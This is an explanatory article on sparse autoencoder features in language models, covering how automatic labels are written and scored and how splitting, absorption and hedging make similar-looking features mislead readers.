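# Telling similar sparse autoencoder features apart, and why their labels can mislead

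## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how it gets its label

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to rebuild the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, from a few active units in a very large set. Each unit is a feature. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers collect texts that activate it and have a second language model summarize what the texts share in a phrase, such as "mentions of coffee and related terms", which becomes the feature's label. An autoencoder can have millions of features, so for almost all of them, people look only at the label.

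Many features on the same theme get nearly the same label even though they behave differently. A label can also fit the examples that activate a feature most strongly but misstate when the feature is active or what it does inside the model. Both problems are easier to understand after seeing where a feature's numbers come from and when it gets its label.

### From tokens to features

Software splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. A token is often a whole word and sometimes a fragment; "cappuccino" is split into several tokens. For each token, the model holds a vector, which is a list of a few thousand numbers (3,584 in Google's Gemma 2 9B). Every layer adds its output to this vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and they often train sparse autoencoders on it at one chosen layer.

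A typical neuron in a model is active in several unrelated contexts, so examining neurons one by one explains little. The usual explanation is that the model represents more things than it has dimensions, giving each thing its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (October 2023) split a layer of 512 neurons in a small model into more than 4,000 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did the same for a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with autoencoders of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. For 82% of the features sampled from the smallest autoencoder, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the autoencoder was not just rediscovering neurons.

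The arithmetic is short. Write x for the activity vector at one token. The encoder, the first half of the autoencoder, turns x into a list f of activations, one for each feature:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of W_enc, together with the matching entry of b_enc, is one feature's rule for firing. The decoder then rebuilds the activity from the activations:

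x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a decoder direction, the vector that a feature contributes to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small, on average over a great many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activation, which pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets its strength. This form assumes that each decoder direction has length one. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, so the autoencoder can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking activations and lengthening directions. A common variant, described in the primer in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations at each token.

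### A three-feature example

Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, and someone trained an autoencoder with three features on it. Let the firing rules be

- feature 1: ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)
- feature 2: ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂)
- feature 3: ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 9)

with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and b_dec at zero. Four invented tokens then give these results:

| Token | Activity x | Activations f | Reconstruction x̂ |
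|---|---|---|---|
| espresso | (4, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| ceramic | (0, 4) | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| mug | (3, 4.2) | (0, 0, 5.4) | (3.24, 4.32) |
| saucer | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |

At "mug", feature 3 has the activation 2 × 3 + 2 × 4.2 − 9 = 5.4 and the other two are silent. The reconstruction is slightly off, with a squared error of 0.24² + 0.12² = 0.072. Features 1 and 2 could have rebuilt the same vector perfectly, with activations of 3 and 4.2. Which description is better depends on λ. At λ = 0.1 the single feature costs 0.072 + 0.54 = 0.612 and the pair costs 0.72, so training favours a dedicated "mug" feature. At λ = 0.01 the single feature costs 0.126 and the pair 0.072, and training favours the pair. Whether a feature for mugs exists at all is therefore partly a matter of how heavily the researcher charged for activation. (It also depends on how many features there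 are to go round, and larger autoencoders tend to split a theme more finely.)

Feature 3's firing rule weighs the two numbers equally, while its decoder direction gives more weight to the second, so what makes a feature fire need not match what it adds. The table also doesn't show why "mug" and "saucer" belong together, or whether feature 3 represents mugs, crockery or something no one has a word for. For this reason, Peng and colleagues distinguish features from concepts. They define a feature as a number that the autoencoder computes and a concept as a quality that one can describe in words. They call a feature interpretable only if its values follow the presence or absence of a single concept.

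Real autoencoders work the same way at a larger scale and have the same imperfections. In the ones Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% that no feature describes. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which still leaves roughly 12 million features to label.

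### From passages to a label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the labelling procedure in enough detail to follow step by step.

The first step was to run a 10-million-token sample of web text through the model and its autoencoder, 256 tokens at a time, and record where each feature fired. This step loses some features. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never fired on the sample, and 30% fired at most 200 times.

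The next step is to choose which passages to show the explainer, the language model that writes the label. The simplest method is to use the top-activating examples, the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. Paulo and colleagues also tried drawing passages from the whole range of activation strengths, which changes the label a good deal. In both cases, they gave the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each, marked the tokens on which the feature fired, and listed the strength of each activation underneath. They expected their method to do badly on features whose pattern is only visible over a whole page, because 32 tokens are too few to show it.

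The explainer model, in this case Llama 3.1 70B, then had to say what the marked tokens have in common. The prompt required a short answer, forbade lists of alternative interpretations, and allowed the model to leave out uninformative examples. These instructions are sensible for getting a readable label, but they also mean that a feature that activates on two unrelated patterns will tend to get a single short phrase as its label.

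Paulo and colleagues estimate that labeling a million features this way costs about 200 dollars, and this low cost is why so many labels now exist. More elaborate versions repeat the process several times. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent for Gemma 2 2B that uses tools to propose, refine and rank hypotheses about a feature. Most labels a reader is likely to see still come from a single pass.

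### Scoring the label

In the last step, another language model checks the label. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, explained in a July 2024 blog post that the label can be treated as a classifier, a rule for predicting whether the feature is active in a given text. Their example is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it covers not only all the texts on which the feature fires (high recall) but also texts with "bus stop", on which it does not fire (low precision). The label "stop after don't" is too narrow. The feature fires on the texts this label covers (high precision), but the label misses those with "won't" (low recall).

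Someone who has to judge an existing label usually puts the question the other way round: taking the label at its word, does the feature behave as described? The errors then belong to the feature and swap names. Under the broad label, the feature's silence at "bus stop" is a miss, since the label says it should fire there. Under the narrow label, its firing after "won't" is a false alarm, since the label says it should not. (For the label as a classifier, "bus stop" would be the false alarm and "won't" the miss.)

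Three scores are in common use.

In **detection**, the judge reads the label and a shuffled set of passages, and marks whether the feature fires on each passage. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages on which the feature fires, spread evenly over ten bands of activation strength, and 100 on which it does not. If the judge accepts 80 of the firing passages and wrongly accepts 20 of the others, it is right on 160 of 200 passages and scores 0.8. A judge that accepts everything or flips a coin scores 0.5.

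**Fuzzing** marks some tokens in every passage. In some passages the marks are on the tokens where the feature fired, and in others they are on tokens picked at random. The judge uses the label to decide which passages are marked correctly. With equal numbers of each, a score of 0.5 means the label didn't help. EleutherAI's early tests used 50 correctly marked passages and 20 incorrectly marked ones, so a judge that approved everything would have been right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore averaged the success rates on the two kinds of passage, which gives such a judge a score of 0.5.

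**Embedding scoring** uses a small model to convert the label and each passage into vectors, and needs no judge. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen passage that activates the feature is closer to the label than a randomly chosen passage that doesn't. Random ordering would score 0.5.

Paulo and colleagues assigned labels to features at random to measure how uninformative labels score, and the median was 0.51 on all three scores. For the labels their pipeline generated, the medians were about 0.76 for fuzzing, 0.74 for detection and 0.68 for embedding. A quarter of these labels scored 0.63 or less on detection, which is not far from chance.

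The scores can disagree in informative ways. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature in Gemma 2 9B whose label describes verbs that tie a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive prose. Its fuzzing score was 0.9 and its detection score was 0.43. When "is" was marked in a passage, the judge could see that it was the right sort of word. But nearly any English sentence contains such a verb, so the judge could not pick out the unmarked passages where the feature fired, and did slightly worse than chance. The label described the right kind of token but gave almost no useful information about the context.

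A high detection score can also mislead because the feature fires on half the passages in the test, whereas most features fire on less than 0.1% of ordinary text. If a feature fires on one passage in a thousand, the judge above, who accepts 80% of firing passages and 20% of silent ones, would correctly accept 80 out of 100,000 passages and wrongly accept 19,980. The feature would fire on fewer than one in 200 of the accepted passages. These figures are invented, and a good label will usually do better on random text, but a label can score 0.8 on a balanced test and still be hopeless for finding the feature's texts in ordinary text.

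Labelling is also circular, which is the starting point of *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). One language model writes the label, another (sometimes the same one) grades it, and there is no true answer to compare either with. Kim and colleagues used one Llama model in both roles. They argue that a model is less likely to favour its own text when sorting passages than when judging quality. That seems right, but it does not address any blind spots that the writer and grader share.

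### What a label such as "coffee" can mean

Someone who says a model has a "coffee feature" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that the passages on which the feature fires most strongly are about coffee, which we can check by reading them. This claim is nearly always true because the explainer wrote the label from similar passages, so confirming it shows very little.

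A stronger claim is that the feature fires on coffee and little else, a property Templeton and colleagues call specificity. Supporting this claim requires texts that weren't used to write the label, including some on which the feature fires only weakly. For each of four features, they had Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand passages on a scale from 0 (the concept is unrelated to the passage) to 3 (the concept cleanly identifies the text on which the feature fires). Passages with strong activations matched the label closely, but the match became looser as activation weakened. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

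In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) ran a small version of this test on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features at each of the model's 32 layers. They wrote sentences for each of the four grades, from vacuum energy in physics up to a man drinking a cappuccino, and measured feature 9463 at layer 18, which is labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". Its average and maximum activation both rose with each grade. This is decent evidence of specificity for this one feature, but it rests on a handful of sentences that the researchers wrote with the label in mind.

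A specific feature may not be sensitive, meaning that it may not fire wherever its concept comes up. The coffee feature, for example, did not fire on some coffee terms, such as "ristretto" and "portafilter". Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to assess than specificity, because it is hard to produce texts about a concept without bias in the choice. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

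The strongest claim is that the model uses the feature to process coffee. Firing data alone cannot establish this. Ronge and colleagues point out that automatic labels are based only on activations, so a feature's effect on the model's behaviour is a separate question. The evidence has to come from intervening on the feature, either by steering, which adds or subtracts its decoder direction while the model runs, or by ablation, which sets its activation to zero.

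Templeton and colleagues studied when a feature for errors in code fires, then tested what it does. The feature fired on a misspelled variable name ("rihgt") in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme. It did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero, which showed that it was not limited to typos in code. These results gave a good account of when the feature fires but, as they noted, not of what it does. They first had evidence of an effect when they forced the feature to a high value on correct code and the model produced an error message for a bug that was not there.

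A feature can also have a clear effect on the model's output even when the passages it fires on show no pattern. EleutherAI describes a feature in a small model, Pythia, that fires on an assortment of function words and punctuation marks. The explainer found no pattern in them, but the feature raises the probability of tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself". A label written from the firing passages alone would have been empty or wrong.

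### A stricter standard

Ronge and colleagues take their definition of when a feature represents a human concept from the philosopher Freiesleben's *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). On this account, a part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions. The part must be active when the model receives instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating the part must take away or change the concept's role in the model's output. In Freiesleben's example, a part of a network represents addition if it is active every time the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to do sums it could do before.

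The second condition exists because the first is easy to meet by accident. Freiesleben reviews research on image classifiers in which as many as 37 units in a single network counted as matching the concept "airplane". When researchers removed units from such classifiers, accuracy on the affected class fell by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that the units do not represent the concept. But many units may represent it jointly, so that removing a few has little effect. The same ambiguity arises when several autoencoder features cover one theme, which makes a small effect from removing one feature hard to interpret.

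The criterion also has a gap. Taken literally, the first condition would be satisfied for every concept by a feature that fired on every token. It rules out misses but not false alarms, so anyone who uses it also needs a test of specificity. The second condition covers two different experiments. In one, someone forces a feature far above its normal range, and if the model starts writing about coffee, this shows that the direction can produce such text. The other removes the feature, and the model was relying on it if it then gets worse at handling coffee. Freiesleben explicitly mentions removal, while Ronge and colleagues adopt a version that mentions only manipulation, and this difference affects how much a steering demonstration proves.

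### Where labels are used

Most people find features through their labels. Neuronpedia, a public website, has a page for each feature with its label, scores and example passages, and users can search the labels. Someone who wants to make a model talk less about a subject can search for it, pick a feature from the results and steer with it, but a wrong label will lead them to steer with the wrong feature.

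Labels also appear on the nodes of circuit diagrams, which show how features influence one another as a model carries out a task. EleutherAI labelled every feature in one such circuit, for a classifier of short biographies, and found that the features they could not explain from firing patterns included some towards the end of the circuit. Readers follow these diagrams label by label, so one bad label in the middle can change how they interpret the whole circuit.

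Researchers also audit models by looking through their features for signs of bias or unsafe behaviour. Kim and colleagues built their tool for people who check features before this kind of work. Peng and colleagues think that autoencoders are most useful when the investigator does not know what to look for, for example when searching for an unsuspected concept that biases a model's decisions. In such a search, the label is the finding. An investigator looking for coffee would notice if the texts were about something else, but one with no expectation can rely only on the label.

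## Why one theme yields many features

Features with nearly the same label can be related in different ways. Each may cover part of the same subject, one may not activate where another does, or they may come from different autoencoders. The labels don't distinguish these cases, so it helps to know how training produces such groups.

### Splitting

The simplest cause is the size of the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues compared features across their three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two decoder directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The 1-million-feature autoencoder had a single "San Francisco" feature. The 4-million one had two features in its place and the 34-million one had eleven, all close to the original in direction but narrower in subject. This pattern is called feature splitting. A larger autoencoder has room for more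 specific features, and a feature for one aspect of the city can reconstruct the activity at a token more accurately than a feature for the whole city.

Within one autoencoder, features that point in similar directions tend to represent similar subjects. Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist regions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Near an immunology feature, they also found a cluster of features for immunity in the legal and social sense, well apart from the medical features.

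Some of the extra features in a larger autoencoder are new rather than split from an existing feature. For example, the two larger autoencoders had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leask and colleagues that when an autoencoder doubles in size, only about a third of the features in the larger one represent something new. The rest cover what the smaller one already represented, with fewer features active at a time.

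How many features a theme gets also depends on how often people write about it. Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own features. A concept was more likely than not to have one once its frequency reached slightly less than one over the number of features that ever fire. For the largest autoencoder, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. Even that autoencoder had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. So many features on one theme may mean only that the theme is common in the training text. A missing feature doesn't mean that the model lacks the concept, because several broader features can specify it together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City.

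Splitting is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B that has one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Either could be labelled "words starting with L", and anyone who needs the general concept can use both. But a split doesn't show whether the model itself represents the two cases separately. Eleven San Francisco features might be eleven things that Claude 3 Sonnet represents separately, or they might be convenient divisions of something continuous.

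The second possibility does occur, at least in small experiments. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes autoencoders trained on points around a circle. Two numbers describe each point completely, but the autoencoders could still lower their loss slightly by "tiling" the circle with more features, each firing on a shorter arc. With twelve evenly spaced features, neighbours would be 30 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.87. If a model represented the time of day in this way, an autoencoder might have a dozen features that a labeller would call "times of day", with no natural boundary between them.

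### How a specific feature silences a general one

Absorption is harder to spot than splitting because the general feature still exists but fails to activate on some inputs that fit it. The sparsity penalty causes absorption.

Suppose a general concept, such as "starts with S", has direction p, and a specific one, such as the word "short", has direction c. Both directions have length one, and they are perpendicular. Because "short" starts with S, the general concept applies whenever the specific one does. If both have strength 1, the activity at the token "short" is p + c.

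An autoencoder with one feature for each direction rebuilds this vector perfectly when both features are active at 1, giving a penalty of 2 (leaving out the factor λ). A single feature with the decoder direction (p + c)/√2 also rebuilds it perfectly, but with an activation of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41.

To get the saving, the feature for p has to switch off at "short". Its firing rule can do this by subtracting c:

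- feature for p: ReLU((p − c) · x), with decoder direction p
- merged feature: ReLU(√2 c · x), with decoder direction (p + c)/√2

On another word that starts with S, x is p, and the activations are 1 and 0. On "short", x is p + c, and the activations are 0 and √2. Both cases reconstruct x exactly, and this works because c never occurs without p. The reverse merger would fail because a general feature that also carried c would add "short" to every word that starts with S.

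Training does not have to find this solution in one jump. Let the specific feature take over a fraction δ of p's content, so that p's own feature fires at 1 − δ. The penalty at "short" is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily as δ grows:

| Share of p absorbed | Activation of p's feature | Activation of the specific feature | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
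| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues prove the same result for decoder directions of unrestricted length, where the penalty is 2 − δ and falls to 1. The saving over a whole text collection is modest. If p applies to 25% of tokens and c to 5%, the average penalty per token drops from 0.30 to 0.27. But the saving doesn't worsen reconstruction or require additional features, so the training objective favors it.

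In this example the merged feature and p's feature have a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, yet they never fire on the same token. If c were five times as strong as p, the merged direction would consist mostly of c, and its cosine similarity with p would be only about 0.2. A search for near neighbours by direction could then miss the feature that stops p's feature from firing.

The general feature's label will usually omit the exception. "Short" cannot appear among the marked tokens in the feature's top-activating examples, so the explainer correctly describes the many other words there that start with S. A detection test will rarely expose the error unless the passages where the feature is inactive happen to include "short".

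### The first-letter experiments

Showing that this happens in real models requires a concept whose every instance is known in advance. Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activity in the residual stream at the token for that last word. They then trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that uses one direction in the activity, on 80% of the tokens and kept the rest for testing. Finally, they looked for the autoencoder feature that best matched each probe, using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public autoencoders for Gemma 2, in sizes of about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

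No autoencoder matched the probes. When the average number of features active per token, called L0, was low, the letter features rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right ones. When L0 was high, they missed fewer right words but fired on wrong ones more often.

For example, feature 6510 in a layer 3 autoencoder with an L0 of 59 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. It does not fire on "short"; feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction as feature 6510 would have.

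Similar directions are weak evidence about what the model uses, so Chanin and colleagues also ablated each feature at "short" and measured how far the model's score for the letter S fell relative to the average for the other 25 letters. Ablating feature 1085 had an effect above 6, while ablating any other feature had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the S component from feature 1085's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. So the model was getting its information about the first letter through a feature that anyone would have labelled "short".

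To count such cases, they took the words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main letter features. They counted a word as absorbed if ablating one feature had an effect at least 1.0 larger than ablating any other, and if that feature's direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe's. Absorption appeared in every autoencoder they tested, including ones they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer active features per token. A user therefore can't avoid absorption by choosing a wider autoencoder, which produces more specific features but also more cases where a main feature fails to activate on a word it should cover.

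The count is probably too low. It leaves out words where the main feature fires weakly and words where several features share the absorbed content. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has already moved the spelling information to another token by then, so ablating at the word itself changes little.

### When absorption appears

Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Chanin and colleagues also built toy data from four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. They trained autoencoders with four features on this data. When the directions occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. Absorption appeared between the first two directions when the second was made to occur only together with the first, with everything else unchanged. The other two directions were unaffected.

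Real concepts are less tidy, and the tests with looser conditions gave what they call partial absorption. In one test the strength of the general direction p varied a little from token to token. A merged feature has a fixed mixture of p and c and cannot follow such changes, so p's own feature fired weakly to make up the difference:

| Strength of p | Strength of c | Activation of p's feature | Activation of the specific feature |
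|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

A feature can therefore activate weakly on a good example of its concept, which is a reason not to treat weak activations as noise.

In another test, c occurred without p 5% of the time. When both were present, p's feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1, and in a similar setup with a heavier sparsity penalty, it did not fire at all. Absorption also appeared without an explicit penalty, in an autoencoder that keeps a fixed average number of features active, because switching off p's feature lets another feature be active.

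The firing rules above suggest that tying the encoder and decoder weights could prevent absorption. Absorption requires p's feature to read along p − c but write along p, whereas tied weights make every feature read and write along the same direction. In toy models, tying the weights removed absorption, even when ten directions were represented in nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was then no longer perfect. These experiments did not extend to a language model.

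The word "absorption" has another use that points the opposite way. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, mean by it that several specific concepts collapse into one shared direction. Suppose k of them are active at once, say apple, banana and pear, and each consists of a common "fruit" direction plus its own part of length α. Suppose also that the penalty charges λ for every active feature, whatever its strength. Coding each fruit separately costs λk and leaves no error. Coding only "fruit" costs λ plus an error of α²k. The shared feature is cheaper when

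λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two fruits and about 0.31 with five. When only one fruit is active, the shared feature is never the better strategy, so the formula matters most for activity that mixes several related concepts. The formula also compares only the two pure strategies, while trained autoencoders can mix them. When someone reports absorption, it helps to check whether they mean a general feature that fails to fire on some cases it should cover or one that has replaced the specific features.

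### Composite features, mixed features and other layers

Absorption requires one concept to imply another, but two independent concepts can also end up in one feature if they often occur together. The standard example, which Bussmann and colleagues repeat, is a feature for "red triangle" in place of separate features for "red" and "triangle". As before, one feature is active instead of two, but the dictionary has to be larger. Three colours and three shapes need six separate features or nine composite ones.

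Composite features resemble one another because they share parts. If "red", "triangle" and "square" have perpendicular directions of equal strength, then "red triangle" and "red square" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even if no token ever activates both. Researchers have looked for such parts by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues report a case in which this split an "Einstein" feature into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Its neighbours could therefore include features for other physicists, other Germans and other words starting with E.

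An autoencoder that is too small can instead mix correlated concepts into one feature, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, they trained an autoencoder with a single feature on data with two directions, the second of which occurred only alongside the first. The feature should ideally have tracked only the first, but it also included the second at about a quarter of the first's weight, because rebuilding both imperfectly gives a lower average error than rebuilding only one. Hedging affects both the firing rule and the decoder direction, and it requires only that the concepts be correlated. When the two directions were negatively correlated, the feature included a negative amount of the second.

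The researchers also found hedging in a language model, Gemma 2 2B. They added one feature to an autoencoder that had 8,192 and continued training. The new feature came to represent style sheets in web pages. The existing feature that changed most was one for "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets. Until then, that feature had included part of the style-sheet direction. Hedging was worst in small autoencoders but still occurred with 65,536 features.

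Finally, many similar features have never been in the same autoencoder. Researchers usually train a separate one for each layer, and the residual stream carries much of its content from one layer to the next. A concept that an early layer writes can therefore produce a feature in the autoencoder for every later layer. In the public autoencoders that Ronge and colleagues used, nothing in the training connects a feature at layer 18 with one on the same theme at layer 19. Their numbers are arbitrary too. The directions need not agree either: in a small model, Pythia 160M, Zhang and colleagues found that families of related nouns had a different shared direction at layer 6 than at layer 11. (Two training runs on the same layer can also produce different features.)

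### Designs that reduce absorption

The best-known remedy is Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. Its features have a fixed order. In the main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activity on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on in five steps up to 65,536. The smallest group has no room for a "short" feature, so a feature for words that start with S has to fire on "short" or the group's reconstruction gets worse. A "short" feature in a later group can then add only what the earlier features missed.

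In one study of a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary autoencoder with 300 features had a feature for female words that fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an ordinary autoencoder with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a general feature for female words that still fired on "Lily".

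On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 features active per token, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, against 0.49 for an otherwise similar standard autoencoder. It needed an average of one feature per letter, compared with three for the standard design. But it explained 70% of the variance in the model's activity instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. These absorption rates are not directly comparable with those in the original first-letter study. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that SAEBench, the standard test suite that Bussmann and colleagues used, replaces the ablation with a measure of how much each feature contributes along the probe direction.

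Matryoshka training has a less visible drawback, which is that its inner groups are in effect small autoencoders, and small autoencoders are prone to hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues conclude that the training reduces absorption but increases hedging. Absorption subtracts the specific concept from the general feature's firing rule, while hedging adds it, so they tried to make the two cancel by giving the inner groups less weight in the loss. In a toy model, suitable weights made them cancel almost perfectly. On Gemma 2 2B, weighting each group 0.75 times as much as the next larger one gave better results on several tests than either the standard or the ordinary Matryoshka design. Both problems remained, and no single set of weights can balance every feature.

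Some of the evidence for these designs has since weakened. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined two SAEBench scores on which Matryoshka autoencoders had done especially well. Both measure how cleanly ablating a few features removes one concept. In some settings both scores got worse the longer an autoencoder trained, so they can't be measuring quality. The audit did not cover the absorption score, so the drop from 0.49 to 0.05 stands but has not had the same scrutiny. Better support comes from *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which used artificial data with known directions and found that Matryoshka autoencoders recovered those directions best, despite poor reconstruction.

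Newer designs try to avoid the loss in reconstruction. *C²R* (2026) adds a training constraint to a standard autoencoder and reports the lowest absorption and splitting among methods that keep reconstruction high. The comparison excludes Matryoshka autoencoders because they reconstruct less well. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds a hierarchy into the autoencoder and measures absorption on the same first-letter task. Reliance on spelling weakens this whole line of work because, although it gives researchers a known right answer, it doesn't show how often a feature for a city or an emotion has holes. The Gemma Scope features on Neuronpedia come from standard designs, so it is safer to assume they have holes.

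### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms differ in what they imply about two features with similar labels, and most of these implications are testable:

| Origin of the similarity | When the two features fire | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Mostly on different parts of the theme | Each adds the shared content and some detail of its own |
| Tiling | On neighbouring ranges, with some overlap at the edges | Their effects shade into each other |
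| Absorption | The general one is silent or weak where the specific one fires | The specific one also does the general one's work |
| Composition | Each on its own combination | Ablating either removes the shared part along with the rest |
| Hedging | Each on its own concept, sometimes weakly on the other's | Steering with one brings in a little of the other |
| Separate layers | Often on the same tokens | Ablating the earlier one can change the later one, never the reverse |

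Two features that seldom or never fire together may therefore still be closely related. One can distinguish absorption from ordinary splitting by looking at where the general feature fails to fire. A person could have guessed the division between capital and lowercase "L", but nobody would guess that a feature for words starting with S makes an exception for "short". The only way to find such an exception is to test the feature on many examples of the general concept and see which ones it misses.

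Absorption also distorts experiments on what a feature does. Ablating the S feature at "short" changes nothing because its activation is already zero, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter there. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they tried to change the letter the model reported by switching off one letter feature and switching on another. Even in the autoencoders where this worked best, it worked completely for some words and had no effect on others.

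Steering may not separate a general feature from a specific one either. Zhang and colleagues added directions to the activations of Pythia 160M and found that, at the median, the direction for a specific noun raised the model's score for the general category as much as the category's own direction did. So if steering with a "banana" feature makes the model talk more about fruit, that doesn't show that the feature means "fruit". The test has to measure something that a banana feature and a fruit feature should affect differently, such as whether the model mentions bananas more often than pears.

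## Choosing the passages from which a label is written

A label can only describe the passages shown to the explainer. These are usually the passages that activate the feature most strongly, which are easy to collect and tend to share an obvious theme, but show very little of what the feature does.

Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens. In a collection of 10 million tokens it fires 10,000 times, so 20 top examples are 0.2% of its firings. The share depends heavily on how common the feature is:

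| Tokens on which the feature fires | Firings in 10 million tokens | Share covered by 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002% | 20 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.02% |

A random sample this small could still be useful, but top examples show only a feature's strongest activations, and what a feature fires on often changes with strength. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest activations are on the space shuttle. At lower strengths, it also fires on "shuttle" in text unrelated to space, and on "enterprise" in a passage about the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. The label "space shuttle" would fit every top example but leave out these weaker activations.

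### Two checks before reading any examples

It helps to find out first how often the feature fires. Ronge and colleagues found features in the Llama 3.1 8B autoencoders that fire on more than 90% of all tokens. One of them, feature 3179 at layer 15, is labeled as discussions of climate change and its impacts, but it fires on 96.67% of tokens. Even if 1% of the text were about climate change and the feature fired on every word of it, about 99% of its firings would be on other text.

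Nobody needs to read examples to reject that label as an account of when the feature fires. A detection test would not work on it either, because the test needs passages on which the feature is silent. A passage of 32 tokens would contain about 31 firings on average, so there would be practically no silent passages to use. If such a feature means anything, the meaning must lie in how strongly it fires, and a labeller would have to compare strong passages with weak ones. (High frequency is not always suspicious. Another feature on the list, at 93.80%, has a label about symbols and formatting in code, which Ronge and colleagues find less surprising.)

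The other check is whether the feature peaks on the start-of-text token, a marker that software puts at the beginning of every input. Ronge and colleagues list a feature labelled as the word "this" that reaches 245 on the marker, and one for monetary values that reaches 156. Both features reach their recorded maximum only there. The coffee feature also fires on the marker, but about as strongly as on coffee.

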